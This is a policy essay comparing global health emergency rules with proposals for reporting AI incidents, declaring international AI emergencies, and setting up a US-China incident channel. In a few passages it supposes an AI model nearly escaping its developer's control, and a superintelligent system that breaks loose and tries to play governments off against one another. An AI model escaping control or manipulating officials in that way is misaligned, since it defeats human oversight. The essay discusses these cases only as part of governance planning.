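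A state that breaks the rules risks little. Villarreal (2022), in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*, points out that the IHR contain no sanctions. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the 24-hour notification period begins only when officials have assessed the event, and outsiders rarely know when that was. States can take disputes to mediation and then arbitration, but no state has ever brought a case over a failure to report. The only dispute a state has begun, more than fifty years ago, concerned excessive restrictions.

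Paying countries to report is an alternative to punishing them for not reporting. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay out automatically when WHO declared a PHEIC. The amounts would be fixed in advance, with more for poorer countries and nothing for rich ones. This would be fast and simple, but a country would receive nothing if its early report allowed others to stop an outbreak before it became a PHEIC. An AI version would also give the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers, little reason to report, because it would be too rich to qualify.

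### When a company holds the evidence

With AI, a company is usually the first to see the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, their complaints will also reach companies before they reach officials.

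Each company may hold only part of the evidence. The developer knows how its model behaves, while the firm that builds a product on it sees what happens to customers. According to The Future Society, their contracts typically prevent them from seeing each other's data. A developer may also treat its logs and test results as trade secrets, and reporting an incident can bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity.

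The earlier calculation also applies to companies, but the chance of discovery may be much lower. Suppose that reporting the theft of a model's weights would cost a developer $50 million, and that it sees a 5% chance of anyone finding out if it stays silent. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to change its decision. Few legislatures would impose such a fine for failing to report, so making reporting cheaper and concealment easier to detect is more practical.

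An international duty on governments to report would work only if companies had to inform their governments first. *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* warned of a similar problem in global health, where a federal government might lack the authority to collect from its regions the data it must send to WHO. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by generally requiring a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the international one. An AI agreement could set the same condition.

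*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes how the domestic duty could work in the United States. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, examine the system and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

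This would cover the imagined hospital attack better than the current laws do. If a few accounts produced working attack code, that would weaken the claim, so the company would have to report them before it knew of any harm. But the company would also write the claims, and it would have less to report if it promised little or made vague promises. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a weak case.

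A government that receives a report may have reasons not to share it with other countries. Ortega's regime exists to protect one country's national security, and an agency with that task could well classify what it learns. If an AI model has found an unknown flaw in hospital software, an intelligence service may want to use the flaw rather than let other countries repair it. Governments would more easily accept an international duty to report if it covered only what other countries need to protect themselves, such as which software is at risk and how to shield it, and not how the attack works.

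### Learning, accountability and urgent warnings

Most ideas for making companies more willing to report come from industries such as aviation rather than from the IHR, which is sensible given how weak the IHR's own incentives are. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. Their best example of a voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, the aviation regulator. This system differs from Ortega's proposal on almost every point.

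| Design choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Ortega's proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from mistakes | Containing threats and preventing more |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers to a government agency |
| Type of incident | Safety | Threats to national security |
| How far the danger has developed | Includes hazards that have harmed nobody | Any event that weakens a claim in the security case |
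| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, within 24 hours |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | The agency knows the company |
| Action after a report | Feedback on hazards; little use in enforcement | Containment, investigation, orders to improve safeguards |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies accountable for them, because a pilot or a company will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that might impose a fine for it. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

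Voluntary reporting can work well. The aviation system has received over two million reports since 1975 and revealed hazards that no other source had. It succeeded partly because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines, and because the FAA involved the industry early in the design. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

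Some evidence supports mandatory reporting too. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Companies would probably evade an AI law with a vague threshold in a similar way.

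Wei and Heim do not cover emergencies or attacks on AI systems, so their study excludes stolen weights. An urgent warning does not fit either of their two goals well. Officials trying to contain an incident within hours need to know which company and model are involved, so they cannot wait for somebody to anonymise the report. They do not need to settle who was at fault, though. A short first report, with details to follow once the company has investigated, would suit them best. Wei and Heim suggest this phased approach for severe incidents.

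### Making it safer to report

Protecting reports from use in court would remove one of the main reasons not to report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report for a lawsuit. An AI law could state that a report is not an admission of fault, and an international agreement could say the same about a government's notification. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts, or a negligent company could shield its logs from victims by attaching them to a report. Without any protection, companies may keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence than before.

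Competition law is another obstacle, since rival companies that exchange information risk accusations of collusion. The Future Society recommends an antitrust safe harbour, a legal guarantee that companies may share details of incidents, near misses and effective safeguards. It suggests that they could do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A safe harbour would be easy to defend if it excluded prices and release plans. In the hospital case, it would let the developer ask its rivals whether they had seen the same attackers, but it would not require anyone to tell a hospital or a foreign government.

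A confidential intermediary could spread warnings more widely. The Future Society models this on the information sharing and analysis centres used in cybersecurity, which collect sensitive reports from many companies and circulate them without names. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends something similar. Withholding names works best in an industry with many companies. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a description of an unusual model or failure could still reveal which company it came from. An intermediary could still help by removing commercial details and giving every member the same warning at once.

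If a company chooses not to report a hazard, its employees may be the only other people who know about it. The Future Society wants whistleblower laws to cover hazards that have not yet caused harm, and to void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop such reports. It also recommends that companies give staff a way to raise concerns outside the normal management hierarchy. In a health example from the Asia-Pacific interviews, a doctor whose province blocked reports reached the national ministry through somebody they knew there, and the ministry investigated. A protected channel would give the same chance to an engineer without connections. But the proposed protection covers reports to the competent authorities, which would usually mean the engineer's own government. An engineer who warned a foreign government or an international body might still face prosecution for revealing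 secrets.

Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect, because there are no victims seeking compensation. Near misses are also common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim, like The Future Society, favour voluntary reporting for near misses and mandatory reporting for severe incidents. The gravest near misses, such as a model almost escaping its developer's control, may need stricter rules because they are too important to leave to the developer's goodwill.

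### Warnings from outside official channels

The IHR also allow WHO to act when a government does not report an outbreak. In early 2003, the first information about SARS came from phone and internet messages in China's Guangdong province and from ProMED-mail, a private outbreak-reporting service, according to the Transparency Policy Project. These reports led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. The present IHR formally empower WHO to make such enquiries, and Villarreal notes that WHO can publish what it knows if the state fails to respond. This makes concealment more likely to be discovered, so states have less reason to attempt it.

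Its effect is difficult to measure. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?* linked the adoption of the 2005 rules to a shorter delay between ProMED-mail's reports and WHO's. But the delay had already dropped sharply in 2003, which could have distorted the result, according to the study. SARS may have changed governments' behaviour before the rules were adopted.

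Some unofficial sources of information on AI incidents already exist. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor searches the web for media reports, and databases such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from the public. The Future Society wants international institutions to develop shared collections of incidents. However, neither its recommendations nor the Venice statement would give an international body an equivalent of WHO's power to question a government about an unofficial report. This omission is surprising, because that power is one of the most useful parts of the IHR and would be fairly easy to copy. Governments would also need the power to question companies, since otherwise a government could truthfully answer that it did not know.

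The body should also copy WHO's practice of checking reports with the government concerned before publishing them. Anyone can invent a story about an escaped model, and a competitor or hostile state might have reason to. Asking privately lets the government correct a false report before it causes panic.

Outsiders uncovered the Moltbook hole and the Russian influence campaign, and The Future Society finds that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Lawsuits can force companies to release internal records, but usually long after a warning would have been useful. Press reports can be slow to reach a database, as Abraham and colleagues found with self-driving cars. Wei and Heim add that existing databases often lack the technical details needed to learn from an incident, partly because companies and governments contribute little.

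Outsiders are least likely to notice a theft of model weights or a failure inside a laboratory. The Future Society warns that dangerous behaviour often first appears in models that companies use internally, before public release. Whistleblowers and mandatory reports offer the best chance of learning about such incidents.

Unofficial reports would be more useful in the hospital attack. Local newspapers on three continents would probably cover the failures on the first day. An international body that noticed the pattern could ask the governments of the main AI-developing countries whether any company had seen suspicious attack code, and would then understand why the developer's report about the odd accounts mattered. But somebody at that body would first have to suspect that AI was involved, and the newspaper coverage would not mention it.

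## Declaring an international AI emergency

Even if somebody connected the failing hospitals on three continents with the odd accounts at an AI company, someone would still have to decide to tell every government that this was an emergency and that they needed to act together. The WHO Director-General has that job for disease, but nobody has it for AI.

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a December 2025 article for TIME magazine, the legal scholar Jon Truby argues that governments have concentrated on preventing AI disasters and neglected what to do when one happens. He proposes a way to fill this gap. The article opens with a scenario in which card payments fail, ambulances drive to the wrong addresses and people no longer trust emergency broadcasts. At first this would look like an ordinary outage, and it might never become clear that AI had played a part.

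### A playbook built from older treaties

Truby argues that governments already have most of the legal tools they need and only have to agree on when to use them. Besides the IHR and the nuclear accident treaties, the article cites telecommunications agreements that let relief workers switch on satellite equipment without legal delays, and cybercrime conventions that let police forces contact one another at any hour.

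Governments would first agree on a definition of an AI emergency, common triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials knew when a routine incident had become an international one. A global coordinator, named in advance, would bring governments together quickly, with help from technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Countries and companies would use compatible reporting systems to exchange essential information within minutes. The plan would also include an authenticated, analogue means of communication, such as radio, and a list of measures to contain the damage, such as slowing risky AI services or running critical infrastructure by hand.

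Each country would name an AI emergency contact point that can be reached at any hour, much like a national focal point under the International Health Regulations. Countries would also check whether their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure and join exercises that simulate model failures, waves of disinformation and outages across several industries.

Truby does not specify the triggers or the levels of the scale. The eight criteria described earlier could provide much of what is missing. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers its framework as a common reference point that leaves each country free to choose its own response. This freedom would make the framework easier for states to accept, but they would still have to negotiate the containment measures separately.

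The analogue channel is the most distinctive part of the plan. During an outbreak, officials can normally assume that their phones and email work, but an AI emergency might disable digital channels or fill them with convincing fakes. Officials would also need code words or call-back numbers exchanged in person, because a cloned voice works over radio too. To reach the public, Truby wants governments to register trusted senders and message templates beforehand. In *When AI becomes an emergency*, the crisis communication specialist Amanda Coleman similarly advises businesses to arrange face-to-face and analogue communication and to build trust before a crisis begins.

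The editor of the blog Naked Capitalism criticised Truby's emphasis on communication when the blog republished Cecchetti and Lumsdaine's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), an article on dangers to the financial system. The editor complained that Truby presented panic as the real danger and neglected breakdowns that nobody could readily repair. This is only partly fair, since Truby's playbook includes containment. But Truby does assume that technical plans for restoring networks already exist, and experts at the Athens Roundtable thought many such plans existed only on paper.

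### Truby's definition and the health one

Truby's definition has the same broad shape as the IHR definition of a PHEIC, with a higher bar and a narrower subject.

| Element | PHEIC | Truby's AI emergency | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Extraordinary | Extraordinary | Copied |
| Danger to others | A public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease | A risk of severe harm across borders | Adapted, with severity added |
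| Need for joint action | May require a coordinated international response | Exceeds any single country's capacity to cope | Stricter |
| Cause | Any source, known or unknown | The development, use or malfunction of AI, including when officials only suspect it | New |
| Who decides | WHO's Director-General | Not settled, though a coordinator would convene governments | Missing |

The test of capacity probably comes from disaster law, on which Truby's research draws. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope". Truby's version is stricter and would make it harder to raise an early alarm. Read literally, it would exclude an attack that the United States could manage and Malawi could not. It would also require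 someone to say publicly that a government could not cope, which few ministers would welcome on the first day. Tedros could declare the Ebola emergency of 2026 after about ten confirmed cases because the IHR require only that an event may need a joint response.

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. Truby asks who should decide that an incident has become an international emergency, but the playbook gives the coordinator only the power to convene. Like the Venice statement, the playbook does not rule out a veto by the country where the incident began.

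### When AI is only a suspect

Truby argues that the definition must cover events in which AI is only one of several plausible causes, so that governments can act before investigators are certain. Health officials already act before a cause is confirmed. In February 2016, WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over a cluster of babies born with abnormally small heads in Brazil, when scientists suspected the Zika virus but had not proved the link.

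Uncertainty about the cause matters more for AI, however. The IHR cover health dangers from any source, so the cluster in Brazil would have been a valid emergency even if Zika had turned out to be harmless. But declaring an AI emergency would be a mistake if AI turned out to have played no part in the event.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, written by a humanitarian worker, describes the outage as a glimpse of what an AI crisis might look like. CrowdStrike traced it to an ordinary software error within hours, but at first an outsider could reasonably have suspected an attack. Under Truby's definition, a coordinator could have declared an AI emergency that morning and had to withdraw the declaration by the afternoon.

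The right response also depends on the cause. Engineers can undo a faulty update by restoring the old version, but that may not remove an attacker who is still inside the network, and wiping the machines could destroy evidence of the attack.

A better design would follow the IHR more closely and define the emergency by its effects, for example as the simultaneous failure of essential services in several countries, whatever the cause. Officials could then warn hospitals immediately and suspend an AI model only when the evidence pointed to it. This would overlap with the work of cybersecurity agencies, and it would miss a model that had escaped its developer's control but not yet caused any damage. Such cases need a separate trigger, but officials would already know that AI was involved.

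### The Future Society's crisis framework

The Future Society pays more attention to the stages before an emergency. Its explainer on AI crises, as summarised in the organisation's *International AI Governance*, examines how an international framework could stop hazards from escalating. For incidents that cross borders, the organisation wants common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response mechanisms. Ideally, officials would contain an incident while it was still small and never need to declare an emergency. In a newer report, introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), the organisation judges the existing mechanisms for sharing information about such risks and responding to them inadequate.

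According to the humanitarian worker's essay, The Future Society also distinguishes three types of incident: failures of safety and reliability, breaches of security and privacy, and malicious use. Each needs a different institutional response. For example, a bank would turn to its supplier and regulator if its AI system started approving bad loans, but to the police if it were attacked. The categories are sensible for planning but could mislead officials in the first hours of an incident. The hospital attack would look like a failure of reliability until someone found the attackers, so the wrong team might respond first. A PHEIC avoids this problem because one alarm covers every kind of health event.

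The framework draws only a little on global health. In its report on the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society lists public health as one of five fields with decades of relevant experience, alongside aviation, nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and financial services. The idea of adding AI codes to health records comes from disease surveillance. The policies that would require developers to describe catastrophic scenarios and how they would prevent them come from industries that handle dangerous materials or machinery, and the automatic safeguards come from stock exchanges. None of the Roundtable's recommendations copies an IHR rule or creates an international declaration.

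The national recommendations come close to a procedure for declaring an emergency. Governments would set thresholds for using emergency powers and decide in advance who leads, because confusion about authority wastes time in a crisis. Internationally, The Future Society would rather countries have systems that can exchange information than identical rules. Some experts at the Roundtable doubted that countries with different tolerances for risk could agree on a common standard. Countries would probably disagree most about when to declare an emergency, so someone needs the authority to declare one before they all agree.

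### What a declaration would unlock

A PHEIC has few direct legal effects. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless WHO renews them. It also attracts attention and helps raise money, but no state has to follow the recommendations or contribute anything.

In an AI emergency, attention alone would help on the first day, since a hospital manager who has heard about an emergency elsewhere will take a strange error message more seriously. Specific advice, such as which software to disconnect, would help much more. Money would matter less than in an outbreak, because copying a software repair costs almost nothing, while vaccinating a province is expensive. But countries with few specialists would still need engineers from abroad.

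The greatest benefit of a declaration could be access to information. States could agree that it lifts some of the confidentiality that normally protects company reports, letting investigators in one country see technical evidence held in another. They would have to write this into their own laws beforehand, because a declaration by an international official cannot change what a company may lawfully disclose.

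Slowing or switching off a service is harder, because the power to do so is spread among several parties.

| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Close accounts, block certain requests, slow or suspend a model | Controls only the copies it runs or manages |
| Cloud company | Cut off the machines on which a model runs | May not know which customer is running it |
| Government of the country where they are based | Order either company to act | May lack the legal power or want to protect its own industry |
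| Other governments | Block the service at home | Cannot stop it elsewhere |
| Hospitals, power companies and other users | Disconnect AI tools and work by hand | Staff need to have practised |
| International coordinator | Ask all of the above to act | Cannot compel anyone |

The Grok deepfakes exposed these limits. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Indonesia banned the chatbot but could not make other countries do the same. The British regulator demanded answers but could enforce its demands only in Britain, and California's attorney general acted under state law. A declaration would have given these governments a common position, but no control over xAI's servers.

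In most emergencies involving a commercial model, the declaration would amount to a request to the United States or China. The UN Security Council can bind states, but either country could veto its decision. The request might still work if the company's home government had already agreed to honour it, or if the company feared bad publicity from refusing.

Switching off a model can also cause harm. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine warn that if many financial firms rely on a few AI providers, each provider becomes a single point of failure. Suspending one to stop a criminal group could interrupt payments or medical work unrelated to the attack. A containment list therefore needs smaller steps before a complete shutdown. In the hospital attack, the developer could first block unverified accounts from writing attack code, then suspend the coding service for everyone, and keep the model available to doctors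 throughout.

Even a well-prepared coordinator may be too slow. The humanitarian worker's essay points out that AI agents acting without supervision could spread a failure across networks in minutes. The Future Society wants the leading developers to install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset threshold. The idea is modelled on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too violently. Circuit breakers could contain an incident in its first minutes, and officials would then decide whether to extend the pause and whom to warn. Developers would need to test them carefully, since an attacker who learned the threshold could trigger a shutdown.

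### Truby's case for the United Nations

Truby would place the system within the United Nations, partly because of its broad membership. An AI emergency could harm countries on both sides of any alliance, and rival coalitions would duplicate one another's work. Through the UN, countries without advanced AI could also get technical help, and the burden would not fall on only a few powers. Truby argues that extraordinary powers over networks used by billions of people must be lawful, proportionate and open to review, and expects the UN to both legitimise and restrain those powers.

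Declaring an international AI emergency does not require a new agency. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the existing UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* instead proposes a new international agency, which a coalition of committed states could start on its own.

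The argument about membership is strong for warnings, because the victims could be anywhere, but weaker for containment, where two or three governments matter far more than the rest. The humanitarian worker also favours the UN, partly from seeing neutral institutions keep emergency work going across the front lines in Sudan, but concedes that its legitimacy may be waning. That would matter because a neutral body is useful only while the major powers still respond to it.

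In a second TIME article, Truby has since extended the plan to an AI that is more capable than any human team and escapes human control. The article, summarised in Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, again calls for a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. It adds a single authorised channel for communicating with the system, and raises the question of who could legitimately speak for humanity. A single channel would stop the system from playing one government off against another. However, the system would also know exactly whom to persuade, so the person speaking should not be able to grant concessions alone.

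### More than one level of alarm

Until recently, the IHR had only one level of international alert, the PHEIC. In January 2020, the Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus was split over whether to recommend declaring one, and members suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level. The Director-General declared a PHEIC a week later.

WHO's member states amended the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that spreads widely within and between several states, exceeds the capacity of their health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government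 and society.

The committee had wanted a level below the PHEIC, but the amendment added one above it, so it did not solve the committee's problem. It does suggest that Truby's test of capacity would fit better at the higher level. Under the amended IHR, an event can be an emergency before it overwhelms anyone, and overwhelmed health systems are part of the definition of the higher level.

A simple calculation shows why lower levels are worth having. Officials should take a measure if

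p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, H is the harm the measure would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose that both a warning to hospitals and the suspension of a popular AI model would prevent $1 billion in damage. If the warning costs $5 million in staff time, it is worth sending at any probability above 0.5%. If the suspension costs the model's users $400 million, it is justified only above 40%. With a 10% chance that the attack is real, officials should send the warning and leave the model running. A single alarm that triggered both measures would come too late for the warning or too early for the suspension.

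The AI proposals go further than the health rules in distinguishing levels of severity. Truby asks for a graded scale, and the framework by Gomez and colleagues already separates alerts from full escalation.

### Political pressure

Declaring an emergency requires judgement, so governments and companies will try to influence the decision. Experts also disagree even when nobody is pressuring them. In July 2022, Tedros declared mpox a PHEIC although nine members of the Emergency Committee opposed it and six supported it. The decision was defensible and the IHR allowed it, but a similar vote on an American or Chinese AI model would start a diplomatic dispute. The model's home government would suspect, sometimes correctly, that a rival was trying to damage its industry.

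Agreed triggers would help, because a coordinator could point to a published rule, but they would not remove the pressure, since somebody must still supply the facts. If the trigger is loss of control over a model, only the developer and perhaps its government know whether it has happened. A government that could no longer argue about the threshold might withhold the logs instead. The triggers therefore need to include signs that outsiders can see, such as failing hospitals in several countries.

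Governments could also abuse a declaration at home, for example by using an AI emergency to block chatbots or social networks before an election. The humanitarian worker's essay warns that emergency powers carry a risk of "authoritarian capture". The review Truby demands would partly address this. So would automatic expiry, which the IHR apply to temporary recommendations after three months. That would be far too long to suspend a widely used service, and a limit of a few days, with published reasons for any extension, would be more suitable.

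### The cost of false alarms

Real AI emergencies are likely to be rare, so even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. The World Internet Conference counted over 7,900 incidents in 2024. If four of them had been true emergencies, and officials had recognised all four but also wrongly declared emergencies for 0.5% of the rest, about 40 declarations would have been false and fewer than one in ten would have been correct.

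Repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore the coordinator. Even one alarm can damage trust if the danger turns out smaller than people feared, as happened when critics accused WHO of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic. But if the coordinator waits for certainty, it may declare an emergency too late to prevent the harm.

A limited alert can reduce the damage to trust if officials are honest about what they know. They could announce that hospitals in four countries have lost the same system, that nobody knows why, and that other hospitals should disconnect it until the next announcement in three hours. If the cause turned out to be a faulty software update, the advice would still have been sound, and officials would not have blamed AI without evidence.

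## Which body would receive warnings and coordinate the response

A warning works only if hospitals and governments recognise the sender. WHO fills this role for disease, but no organisation has the same standing for AI. A body taking on this role would need members wherever victims might be, a way to get technical evidence from the companies that hold it, and staff who can act within hours. Both the United States and China would also have to accept it. No current proposal meets all these conditions, and the proposals differ most on how many countries should take part.

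### A platform at the United Nations

Truby argues for the UN because of its broad membership and legitimacy. The fullest plan for a UN system is in a November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on the report. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but no leading American AI developer took part.

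The report treats the IHR as one precedent among several, a reference for sharing information, warning early and responding quickly across borders. It takes inspections combined with technical help from nuclear safety, regular scientific assessments from climate policy, binding rulings on disputes from trade, and common standards and accident investigations from aviation and shipping. It argues that none of these models can simply be replicated, because AI systems change quickly, act with some autonomy and reach into almost every industry, so their effects spread further and no single field of regulation contains them. That is a fair reason for caution, but the report does not go through the IHR rule by rule to show which would fail for AI, so it mostly borrows functions rather than specific rules.

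Their chapter on major risks notes that states have no international mechanism they can activate quickly to stop dangerous research or block a harmful deployment, a gap the Venice group left mostly unexplored. They recommend an agreement on keeping AI under human control, worldwide monitoring and joint testing of the most advanced models, and international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. If a catastrophe threatened, countries would also jointly suspend hazardous research, halt deployments, and restrict the flow of money and technology.

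An appendix matches each recommendation with an existing institution. For the emergency mechanism it gives the IHR Emergency Committee, which is a poor match because neither the committee nor WHO's Director-General can close a laboratory or freeze a bank account. A better precedent for those powers would be something like UN sanctions. The match is closer for routine monitoring, which would require companies and research institutes to assess risks in a standard way and share the results. The appendix compares this to disease reporting under the IHR and to aviation incident reports. For cross-border reports about dangerous models, it cites the nuclear accident convention instead of the IHR.

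The platform would get its mandate from the UN General Assembly and build on the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Chatham House also suggested. It would coordinate work now spread across the UN, such as UNESCO's on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union's on technical standards. Conventions could gradually add binding duties and some power to oversee how states carry them out.

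The plan's main strength is its broad membership. According to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference, only seven countries had joined all seven of the major AI governance initiatives it covered, and 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none. Most of those 118 were in the Global South. Many of the thirty countries affected in the imagined hospital attack would probably be among the 118.

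The plan's main weakness is its slowness. It notes that international negotiations usually take years, while AI changes within months or even weeks. Under the plan, experts would discuss routine risks, professional bodies would handle risks in a particular sector, and national representatives or leaders would take up the gravest ones. This arrangement suits a slow debate about a new kind of model, but in an attack that unfolds within hours, it would leave the most urgent decisions to the people who are hardest to assemble. A duty officer would need authority to send the first warning before any leaders convene.

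The platform would also depend entirely on governments to share evidence with it, and the governments of the United States and China could obtain the most.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

That dependence is a good reason to start with those two governments. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after President Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, Karson and Koh of the AI policy think tank IAPS provisionally recommend a dedicated line for urgent AI incidents. American officials might need to reach Chinese specialists quickly if, for example, criminals stole a model's weights or somebody used a compromised AI system to attack infrastructure in several countries.

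The existing hotlines are unsuitable. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the US and Chinese militaries. The people who answer may not understand AI well enough to interpret a report. Politics has also disrupted the hotlines' use. Calls on the main Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after US and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the military link during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

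Karson and Koh therefore want to keep the new line away from the military and from most political disputes. It would carry only technical facts about incidents, and neither side would have to report anything or act on what it heard. Staff would use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that they knew one another and noticed if something stopped working. On the American side, the State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has agreements to test the leading American developers' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of Chinese models. Involving these agencies would give the line better access to technical evidence than a new UN office would have.

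Karson and Koh list public health among the fields whose lessons they used, along with nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. They favour a bilateral line because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and because an arrangement with few parties is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing agendas. Neither reason is specific to health, though. The record of the IHR would partly support their choice. Governments delayed reporting despite a binding duty to report within 24 hours, so the lack of such a duty in a voluntary line might matter less than it seems. But a bilateral line would leave out most of the countries that an AI attack could damage.

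The line's definition of an incident is also narrower than the IHR's definition of a health event. It covers discrete events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes problems that develop slowly, which avoids the problem of harms with no clear beginning. Clearly hostile acts attributed to a state would go through other channels.

This exclusion is politically sensible, since neither government would calmly discuss its own attacks, but it removes some of the most serious cases. It would rule out Gomez and colleagues' first test case, the espionage campaign by a group linked to China. Officials also often do not know who is responsible in the first hours of an attack. If American officials waited to find out whether criminals or a state had attacked the hospitals, Chinese hospitals would lose the time when a warning was most useful. The two sides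 would have to agree to send the technical facts first and argue about responsibility elsewhere.

China might demand concessions in exchange for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Karson and Koh think this is less likely if both governments feel equally exposed. They see signs of that in Xi's warnings about loss of control and in Washington's reaction to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released only to a limited group. They accept that neither country has good incident reporting at home, but would start building the line now because that will take time too.

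*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an unsigned one-page plan, shows how hard it is to choose triggers for such a line. Governments would report within 48 hours any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses a financial threshold of $1 billion, which is 5,000 times as high. A faulty AI system at one online retailer could lose more than $200,000 in an afternoon, so the specialists on the line would spend most of their time on minor commercial failures. The 48-hour deadline would also allow a government to wait two days before reporting an attack.

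### What the two presidents agreed

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments adopted the basic idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said the countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents". The two countries also created a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

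Each government published one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence defines an incident, names the offices that will answer, or sets a date for the line to open. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The channel is best understood as a political commitment whose working rules have yet to be set. The difference in names could also matter, because an American official might take "super intelligence incidents" to mean only failures of the most advanced models, while a Chinese counterpart might expect to hear about any AI-assisted attack.

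Encouragingly, economic officials in New York had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, so the idea did not come only from the military. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If they keep the two efforts separate, as Karson and Koh advise, the AI channel has a better chance of surviving the next dispute over Taiwan.

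The agreement also contradicts the advice of the World Internet Conference, which had warned ten months earlier that bilateral deals and "small cliques" were weakening international rules. That criticism is stronger for trade standards than for emergencies. A private agreement on standards can shut other countries' companies out of a market, but a private warning line harms a third country only if the two powers withhold warnings from it.

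### A response centre for willing states

Countries outside the two-power line have reason to want a body of their own. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, asked a panel whether an international incident response centre should be a priority. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, replied that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important things to build. He said the OECD and its partners were working on a common framework for reporting AI failures and near misses, which over time "could evolve" into such a centre. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

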